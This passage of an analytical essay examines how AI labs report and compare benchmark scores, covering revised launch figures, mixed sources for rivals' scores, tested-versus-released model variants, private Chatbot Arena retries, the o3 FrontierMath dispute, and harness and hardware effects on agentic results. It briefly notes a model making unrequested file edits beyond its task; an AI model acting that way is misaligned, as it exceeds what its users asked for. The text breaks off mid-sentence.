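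Noise could plausibly explain the FrontierMath changes. All the percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's score went from 36 solved problems to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. Repeated runs would be expected to differ by a few problems. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another. If two runs differ only by chance, it makes sense to average them, or at least to say which one the table shows and why.

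The hallucination scores, which measure misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, are harder to judge. In the first figures, Astra makes about a third as many of these claims as Sol, and the replacement figures would have made it nearly a fifth. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of a drop from 4.2% to 2% could be chance. Reuel and Hardy also said that a company can rerun a test under different conditions very quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing".

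OpenAI's two accounts of the recent-flaws ExploitBench score don't fit together well. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a footnote it added later, OpenAI instead attributes the 5.5% to a step limit that real customers wouldn't face. Both could be true, in which case neither number describes what a customer would get. Astra's improvement is about sevenfold with the lower figure and a little over threefold with the higher one.

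OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch, from 98.6% in the draft that journalists received under embargo to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize reports both scores for OpenAI's type of harness, 98.6% at the maximum effort setting and 99.9% at "high", two settings lower. OpenAI was probably just applying its rule of reporting the best score at any effort setting. More effort should improve the score if it changes it at all, so the extra 1.3 points look like luck from reporting the best of six results.

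I doubt the revisions show that OpenAI was manipulating the table. OpenAI reversed the largest changes in Astra's favour within two days, while the two Claude models kept their better HealthBench scores, which came from OpenAI's own runs. A reporter's questions may have prompted some of the reversals. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and test setup are still changing. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a number. That would help explain discrepancies like the one in the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, which on 10 September still gave Fable 5 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, one problem more than the English version.

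### A comparison with Gemini 4 Carbon

One announcement can show that the opening claims and the full table leave different impressions, but not how common this is or whether anyone intended it. Comparing it with a second company's page is a modest check.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each placed the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index where it suited their own result. OpenAI put an earlier version of the index, on which Astra came fourth, at the bottom of its professional-work group. In November, Google DeepMind opened its table for Gemini 4 Carbon with the index, on which Carbon came first with 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and Astra (57).

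Like the Astra announcement, Google's opens with favourable results but includes some losses in its table. Opus 5.5 beats Carbon on OSWorld 2.1 by 87.2% to 81.5%, and Astra beats Carbon on FrontierSWE 2, a coding test, by 65.5% to 61.2%.

The tables differ most in how many cells are empty. Google's has 17 rows and three rival models, and only five of the 51 rival cells are empty. This makes comparing models much easier, but Google may have been just as selective as OpenAI. A company can fill its table by dropping tests on which rivals have no scores, and it can drop unflattering tests at the same time. Some of OpenAI's cells are empty because it published results that a shorter table would have left out.

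Google's other new model, Gemini 4 Argon, is a better test of whether a benchmark's placement depends on the model's score. Argon came out before Carbon and scores only 50 on the same index. If Argon's launch table also opened with a general index, Google probably just uses that order by default.

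## Competitors' scores and special model versions in comparisons

The scores in one row of a comparison table often come from several different experiments. This is easy to see in the tables from one week in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The tables had many tests and rival models in common.

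### Four scores on DeepSWE

All four companies reported a result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, Astra 74.1% and Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone who looked only at the published benchmarks might conclude that Meta now had the best model for agentic coding and that Anthropic was far behind.

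But each company tested its own model in its own way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives an average over five trials, while OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level. Meta's 75.4% comes from a "max reasoning" setting. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Meta was still holding that setting back for safety testing at launch, so customers couldn't get the advertised performance. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) adds that the result wasn't on DeepSWE's public leaderboard on 4 September, though that was only two days after the release.

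Even if the models had been tested under identical conditions, the order of the top three would mean little. A single-run score of about 74% on 113 tasks has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and only 1.7 points separate Muse Spark from Gemini.

Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's lower score to DeepSWE's hidden tests, which are often written around one reference solution. When Anthropic reviewed the failures, it found that Fable 5.1 had sometimes failed because it did an ambiguous task more thoroughly than necessary, for example by checking inputs and raising errors. Any company that reviews its model's failures will find some unfair ones, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. Still, the explanation is consistent with Fable 5.1's results on FrontierCode, another coding test, which counts any change to a file outside the task as a failure. Fable 5.1's score there falls at higher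 effort because it makes more unrequested edits.

Labs' tables sometimes give slightly different DeepSWE scores for the same model. Google and Meta both took their rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, according to Marie. Their tables list Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, while OpenAI's lists it at 73.7%. The higher figure is probably the lower one rounded to a whole number, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score is likewise 73.0% in Meta's table and 72.7% in OpenAI's. This difference is enough to change which model scores higher. Opus 5 leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 74.0% to 73.7% in Google's table, as transcribed by the software company Vellum, but trails it by 73.7% to 73.8% in OpenAI's.

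### Where the rivals' scores come from

A developer can copy a rival's score from the rival's own report, copy it from a public leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. Most tables mix these methods. Anthropic says it generally uses published results or leaderboards but ran some of the tests on other companies' models itself. Google also uses rivals' own figures by default. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says that, for an earlier model, the company ran rivals' models itself only on tests for which it could find neither a self-reported nor a leaderboard score, such as the 2025 International Math Olympiad.

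OpenAI gives a source for only some of the rival scores in Astra's table, but readers can trace some of the others by matching them to published results. The three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam match Anthropic's exactly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, OpenAI's 52.6% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's own run, while its 21.4% for Fable 5 matches the public leaderboard. Anthropic's own run of Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so mixing the two sources makes the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 look about 3 points larger than it is in Anthropic's runs.

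Marie argues that copying a competitor's published score can be better than rerunning its model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup, provided the source is named and the protocol is the same. The competitor usually knows how to get the best out of its own model and wants to. For some tests, labs have to copy scores because an outside organisation keeps the questions private and runs every model itself.

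When a lab tests a competitor's model, its run can differ from the competitor's own. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Anthropic's run | OpenAI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

Astra scored 63.4% in OpenAI's table, 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5. The lead would have been 0.1 points if OpenAI had used Anthropic's figure for Fable 5. That wouldn't necessarily have been fairer, because a comparison is more useful when the same grader marks every model. The grader probably explains at least part of the difference between the two companies' figures, since all three Claude scores are lower in OpenAI's table, but neither company shows how much.

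Public leaderboards can also be wrong. The leaderboard for Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 76.2%, while Anthropic got 79.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to 11 of the 324 attempts. The leaderboard's software recorded no action by the model in those 11, and the leaderboard counts them as failures.

Marie's main objection is that a new model may get a fresh run in the newest harness, after a search for the best settings, while its competitors are represented by older or lower-effort results. On FrontierCode, for example, only Astra got OpenAI's extra message with coding advice. Anthropic had found that an instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, which cost it points at higher effort, but it left the instruction out of its reported runs. Giving Fable 5.1 similar advice might well have closed Astra's leads of 0.9 and 2.4 points on the two versions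 of the test.

A comparison can also put a company's own older model at a disadvantage. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page compares the new model at "max" reasoning with Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh", a lower setting. The DeepSWE score rises from 55.0% to 75.4%, and some of that gain may come from the extra reasoning. Meta lists the competing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, at their maximum settings.

### One model, several scores

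The largest conflicts that week were over Opus 5's results on two agentic benchmarks: OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and AutomationBench, in which a model carries out office workflows across simulated business apps. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a task only if the model gets every part of it right.

| Benchmark | Opus 5's score | Who reported it | Probable reason for the difference |
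|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% | Anthropic, and Google after it | Revised tasks and grading |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 70.2% | OpenAI | Offline tasks only, official settings |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 68.3% | Meta | Probably an earlier version of the tasks |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | Anthropic and OpenAI | Strict pass or fail |
| AutomationBench | 50.3% | Meta | Probably partial credit |

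Anthropic's 75.4% comes from a new run of Opus 5 that used task files the benchmark's makers had revised in August 2026, along with fixes to the task setup and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the result replaces the figure in Opus 5's original system card and isn't directly comparable with scores on earlier releases of the benchmark. Meta's 68.3% may be that original figure.

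OpenAI used neither number. It listed Opus 5 at 70.2%, a score from a test run by the benchmark's makers that covers only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI says in a footnote that it chose the official settings over Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. Astra scored 72.6% on the same subset, so it beat Opus 5 in OpenAI's table. Compared with the 75.4% in Anthropic's table, Astra would be behind.

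Fixing broken tasks is good practice, and Anthropic reran Fable 5 and Opus 5 so that its three Claude scores would be comparable. But a company that looks for faulty tasks among those its own model failed will mostly find faults that lowered its own model's score. Even if every fix is correct, the revised test could still slightly favour that company.

Meta's use of the older score for Opus 5 narrowed the model's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 but did not change their order. Opus 5's 68.3% is just ahead of Muse Spark's 66.9%, while the newer score of 75.4% would have put it 8.5 points ahead. If Meta ran Muse Spark on the older tasks, the older score was the right one to use. According to Marie, Google took the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement, which favors Opus 5 unless Gemini was tested on the same revised tasks.

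Opus 5's AutomationBench scores probably differ between Anthropic's and Meta's tables because the two labs used different scoring rules. The difference isn't specific to Opus 5, since GPT-5.6 Sol also scores higher in Meta's table (46.7%) than in Anthropic's (19.6%). Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a second way to score the benchmark, by the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any business rules.

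In one of Zapier's example tasks, the agent has to mark a deal as won and send two emails with the right details, without notifying any of three wrong teams. If it does everything except send the second email, it fails under Zapier's rule. Under Artificial Analysis's rule, it should get about two thirds of the credit, because it met two of the three objectives and notified none of the wrong teams.

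Fable 5 scored 48.6% under the more lenient rule and about 17% on Zapier's leaderboard. Meta's figures are close to 48.6%, so it probably used the lenient rule or a similar one, but it doesn't specify the rule in its table. Even with these higher scores, Muse Spark trailed Opus 5, 49.6% to 50.3%.

Part of the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 comes from Fable 5's safeguards. In the results Anthropic reports, Fable 5 got zero for tasks on which its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 could hand the work to another Claude model. In Artificial Analysis's test, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 on about 18% of tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. If they stopped Fable 5 equally often on Zapier's leaderboard, it passed about 21% of the tasks it was allowed to finish, and around 4 of the 14 points that Fable 5.1 gained over it might reflect the handling of refusals.

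### Versions that differ from the public model

Different safeguards can also give the same underlying model different scores. Anthropic offers one model as Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Astra scored 57.9%, so whether it ranks above Anthropic's model depends on which version is used in the comparison.

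OpenAI's table uses Fable's score there, which is the sensible comparison for an ordinary customer. On two other tests, ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, OpenAI puts Mythos scores in the Fable columns and says so in a footnote. A careful reader can tell which version each score belongs to because both companies disclose it.

Meta was much less clear in the best-known dispute over a special version. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417, which was enough for second place. But the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the downloadable model. Meta mentioned this in the announcement, and a note on its chart said the tested version was optimised for conversation, but many readers missed it.

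LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version of Maverick to appeal to voters. LMArena then changed its rules and added the public version, which initially ranked around 32nd. This is an example of variant choice, in which a company tests one version of a model and releases another. Tuning a model for pleasant conversation is reasonable, but the comparison misled people because the rating seemed to describe the model they were about to download.

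An anonymous post that spread at the same time suggested something more serious, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. The writer had supposedly resigned from the company over the model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, said the claim about training was "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality people saw to software that still needed adjusting. The allegation remains unproven.

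In a January 2026 interview, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). This goes further than Meta's own account because it suggests that the company chose variants for more than one test. LeCun's seniority gives the remark weight, although he worked in Meta's research lab, not in the group that built Llama 4.

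Branford and Kraft call this "admitted manipulation of benchmark results", which is stronger than what LeCun said. He described picking different models for different tests. That misleads readers who think one model earned all the scores, but it doesn't mean Meta invented results or trained on the answers.

### Private retries on Chatbot Arena

Three weeks after the Maverick release, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, showed how much testing labs could do in private. Its best-known finding is that Meta privately tested 27 variants. When a lab picks the best of many private attempts, part of the winning variant's lead is luck.

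Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing gave large companies more data. Each time a model answers on the site, its developer can see what the user asked. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received a combined 29.7%. When they trained a small model on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with more of this data could therefore improve its rating without making its model much better at other things.

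LMArena replied that private testing was a published policy, open to every developer, and that it helped companies learn what people prefer. It said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't try them. It also objected that one of the study's simulations treated a company's variants as equally good, when the highest-scoring one might actually be the best.

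The objection about the simulation is fair, but the bias from luck remains, and an open policy still helps the companies with the money to build dozens of variants. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. That is a reason to read the paper's recommendations carefully, but it doesn't change the count of private variants. LMArena also confirmed that it had helped Meta test models before the release.

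The count doesn't show how much the retries inflated Meta's rating. Some of the 27 variants may have been ordinary steps in development, or models of different sizes. Continued voting also helps to correct a lucky score if the winning version stays on the leaderboard. But when the company releases a different version, as Meta did with Maverick, those votes don't measure the public model. LMArena had to test the downloadable model separately.

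### FrontierMath and the two o3 scores

With OpenAI's o3, the concern was who owned the test. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's maths benchmark, and said that no other model had passed 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In January 2025, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for independent testing. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

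OpenAI's undisclosed access to the answers is well documented, but the allegation that it used this access to raise o3's score is not. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but the access only shows that OpenAI could have cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

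Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, roughly 15 points below OpenAI's result. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. OpenAI's result was on a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's was on a later set of 290, so if the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is a little under 4 points.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because of a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from an aggressive computation setting, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The model had also changed by April, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. The two headline figures therefore came from different settings and different versions of o3.

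The change of version and the cut in computation are more likely to explain most of the FrontierMath gap than OpenAI having used the answers. The released o3 also did worse than the December version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that OpenAI hadn't funded. ARC Prize measured 75.7% for the December version at the lower of its two computation settings and 53% for the released model at medium effort. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI had openly trained the December version on some of ARC's public training puzzles.

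## The same model tested under different setups

The two o3 scores on FrontierMath are hard to reconcile because the model, the problems and the amount of computation all changed between the tests. The effect of the setup is easier to measure when testers keep the model fixed and change only the setup.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9%, the figure OpenAI headlined, with a harness called the provider adapter.

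In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model gets a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success, by comparing the number of actions the model took on each level with the median for people who completed it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than that median. This is a demanding standard, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

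A game can run to hundreds of moves, so a player has to remember what it has learned. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly with the standard harness in July, OpenAI examined how the harness handles memory. The model reasons in private text before each move, and the harness deletes that text after the move. The model can still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it has to work out much of the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passes 175,000 characters, the harness also starts deleting the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

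The provider adapter avoids both losses by keeping the private reasoning and condensing old messages (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of deleting them. The games, scoring and model weights stay the same.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
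| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best reasoning-effort setting scores 45 points higher than the worst with the standard harness, but only about 3 points higher with the adapter. This makes sense if most of the extra effort goes into rediscovering things the model had already worked out.

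Oddly, Astra did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. My best guess is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, but nobody seems to have tested that.

Surprisingly, the maximum effort setting was the cheapest with either harness, although more effort usually costs more, as it did for Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Higher effort probably reduces the number of moves a model needs, and each move is another request to pay for. The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) and was about 3.7 times faster.

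### How much of the gain came from the harness

The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch comparison of Astra with Sol had mixed the two harnesses. It also pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

The correction was needed, but the new headline overstates the harness's effect. The new model accounts for more than half of the 92-point gain, whichever change is counted first. With the standard harness for both models, moving from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, and the adapter then added another 37. An OpenAI employee put Sol's likely score with the better settings at roughly 30%. Counting the harness first would therefore credit it with about 22 points and the new model with about 70.

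The comparison with Claude Opus 5 also needs adjusting. ARC Prize says in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while Astra scored 54.8% at high effort with the standard harness. On roughly equal terms, Astra therefore leads by about 25 points, which is still a large lead but far less than the 70 points in OpenAI's table.

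### Should a benchmark test the model or the whole system?

ARC Prize says its standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which gives a model everything it needs to solve a game but leaves it to decide what to write down. Its other harness, the adapter, measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

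OpenAI makes a good case for the second kind of test. It trains its models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning available to them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that deletes it imposes a handicap that users of those products don't face. A shared harness may also give some models more help than others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

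Using the adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The argument for a shared interface is that without one, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better model or from better software around it. A shared interface can also reveal a real difference in ability. Astra reached 62.7% partly by writing very compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, while Sol did far worse under the same restriction. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under this restriction. That seems reasonable as a research goal, but a company choosing a model for its own agents has little reason to care, because it can leave the memory features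 on.

Allowing any harness at all would make the scores nearly useless for comparing models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This gives GPT-5.6 Sol three very different scores on the same public games: 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.4% with Schema. (The last figure is a bit flattering, since the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.)

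François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes Schema from OpenAI's settings. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every API customer can use, even though they create "a potential parity issue" between companies, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The rule is sensible but will be harder to apply when a developer designs a general feature with a popular benchmark in mind.

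By November 2026, the choice of harness also affected which model ranked first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores for three newer models: GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's summary page, *Results*, lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each. The scores listed for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's adapter scores, so the one for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

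| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the adapter and trails it by 11 with the standard harness. The 11-point gap is more informative because the adapter scores are all close to the maximum. Between September and November, OpenAI's best score rose by only 0.1 points with the adapter but by 7.6 with the standard harness, so the standard setup can still measure progress.

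The differences between adapter and standard scores also vary too much for a reader to estimate a model's standard score by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 30 points, from its adapter score. The summary page lists adapter scores in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which came from the standard harness, so readers could easily make the same mistake as The Next Web. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does explain that its results come from two harnesses.

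### Harness and effort across nine benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 could be a special case because its games depend so heavily on memory. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from older models. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. This took 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000. They had to run most of the combinations themselves because earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

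Some of their experiments compared a harness built for one benchmark with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. A score from a specialised harness will tend to overstate how well a general agent would perform for a customer.

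They also found that the best harness for one test depended on the model's developer. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A tester who uses a single harness for every model on that test therefore gives one company an advantage, perhaps unknowingly.

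SWE-agent had already raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points in 2024 by changing the interface and not the model, according to Marie. It replaced the ordinary command line with commands for finding and editing code, designed for a language model to use.

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, using o4-mini and three Claude models. In 21 of the 36, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. Their abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which leaves out the ties. If effort made no difference on average, a little more than half of the comparisons would come out equal or lower by chance. 21 of 36 is close to that, so it isn't good evidence that thinking longer makes agents worse.

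The "high" setting for the Claude models also allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small for a long task. The finding still undermines the assumption that a developer's highest setting always gives its best score.

Keeping everything else fixed was difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that services that resell access could serve compressed versions by default. OpenAI broke several harnesses when it removed an option from its API. The official code for τ-bench, an airline booking test, included a harness whose worked examples came from the benchmark itself, so the researchers had to discard the results they got with that harness.

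Sometimes the harness and the benchmark gave the model conflicting instructions. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent is supposed to leave the answer blank when it can't find the information. One harness instructed the agent to write an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

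### How the test computer changes a coding score

The computer a test runs on can change the result, even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic discovered this by accident when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and published its findings in early 2026. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

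Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced this as a strict limit and shut down a task's container (the sealed-off environment where the agent works) as soon as it went over. The leaderboard used a different provider, which allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then tested one Claude model in six configurations, from a strict resource limit to no limit. As the limit rose to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the agent could try things that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In total,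 removing the limit raised the score by 6 points.

One task involves fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The task therefore favours models that use little memory when the limit is tight, and models that make good use of the available resources when it is loose. Anthropic thinks both abilities are legitimate to test, provided that the tester says which one was tested.

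The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It hasn't measured this effect. If the effect is real, developers have an advantage over outside testers, because they can reserve machines for their own evaluations. An outsider could then get a lower score even if the developer reported its own result honestly.

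Benchmark makers can fix part of the problem. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing limits for version 4.0. The team first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

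### Why agentic scores are more exposed

On a multiple-choice question, the harness only has to send the question, and a program checks the letter the model gives. The prompt can still affect the score, as it may have in Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss, but the test has no earlier turns that the model could forget or software installation that could crash.

A small disadvantage in setup can matter more in an agentic task than on a single question, because it can affect every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent will finish about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If a better harness raises the success rate per step by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, the agent will finish about 61% of the time.

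Real agents do better than this because they can notice a mistake and fix it. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Runs where the agent recovered from an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference is probably because stronger models recover more often and tasks vary in difficulty. Still, a harness that shows the agent a clear error message and lets it try again should do better than one that stops at the error.

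### Setup effects and the gaps between rivals

| What the testers changed | Model and test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness to provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 37.2 points |
| Two memory settings | GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 25.0 points |
| Command line to custom interface | GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 10.7 points |
| Strict limits to unlimited resources | A Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
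| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 points |

The gaps between leading models are often smaller than these. In the September 2026 launches, the four companies' DeepSWE scores spanned 8 points, and the top three were within 1.7 points of each other. SWE-agent's change of interface made a difference of more than 8 points.

Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead below 3 points on an agentic coding leaderboard unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. By that standard, most of the differences between the best models in the coding part of OpenAI's table for Astra don't mean much. For a small test that each company has run only once, 3 points is too low a threshold, because chance alone can produce a larger gap.

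The large effects in the table shouldn't be treated as typical, though. People write about a setup when it makes a striking difference, and ARC-AGI-3's standard harness removes something that long games particularly need. Competent developers also avoid the worst configurations when they test their own models. Scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate range of resources that Anthropic tried on Terminal-Bench. A difference of that size could easily reverse the order of the top three on DeepSWE, but it couldn't explain Astra's 25-point lead over Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

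## How far scores on different benchmarks rise together

A favourable harness or a lucky run can raise a model's score on one test, but it is much less likely to raise its scores on 30 tests run by several organisations. A general capability index therefore combines many scores into one number. One of the best documented is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. The research behind the ECI also shows how much someone who has seen only a headline score can infer about the model's scores on other tests.

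### Putting different tests on one scale

A plain average would be misleading because models take different tests. A model that scores 60% on hard tests may well be better than one that scores 90% on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the models' ability and the tests' difficulty at the same time. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

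where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. GPT-5 has a capability of 150 on the index, so its expected score on ARC-AGI is

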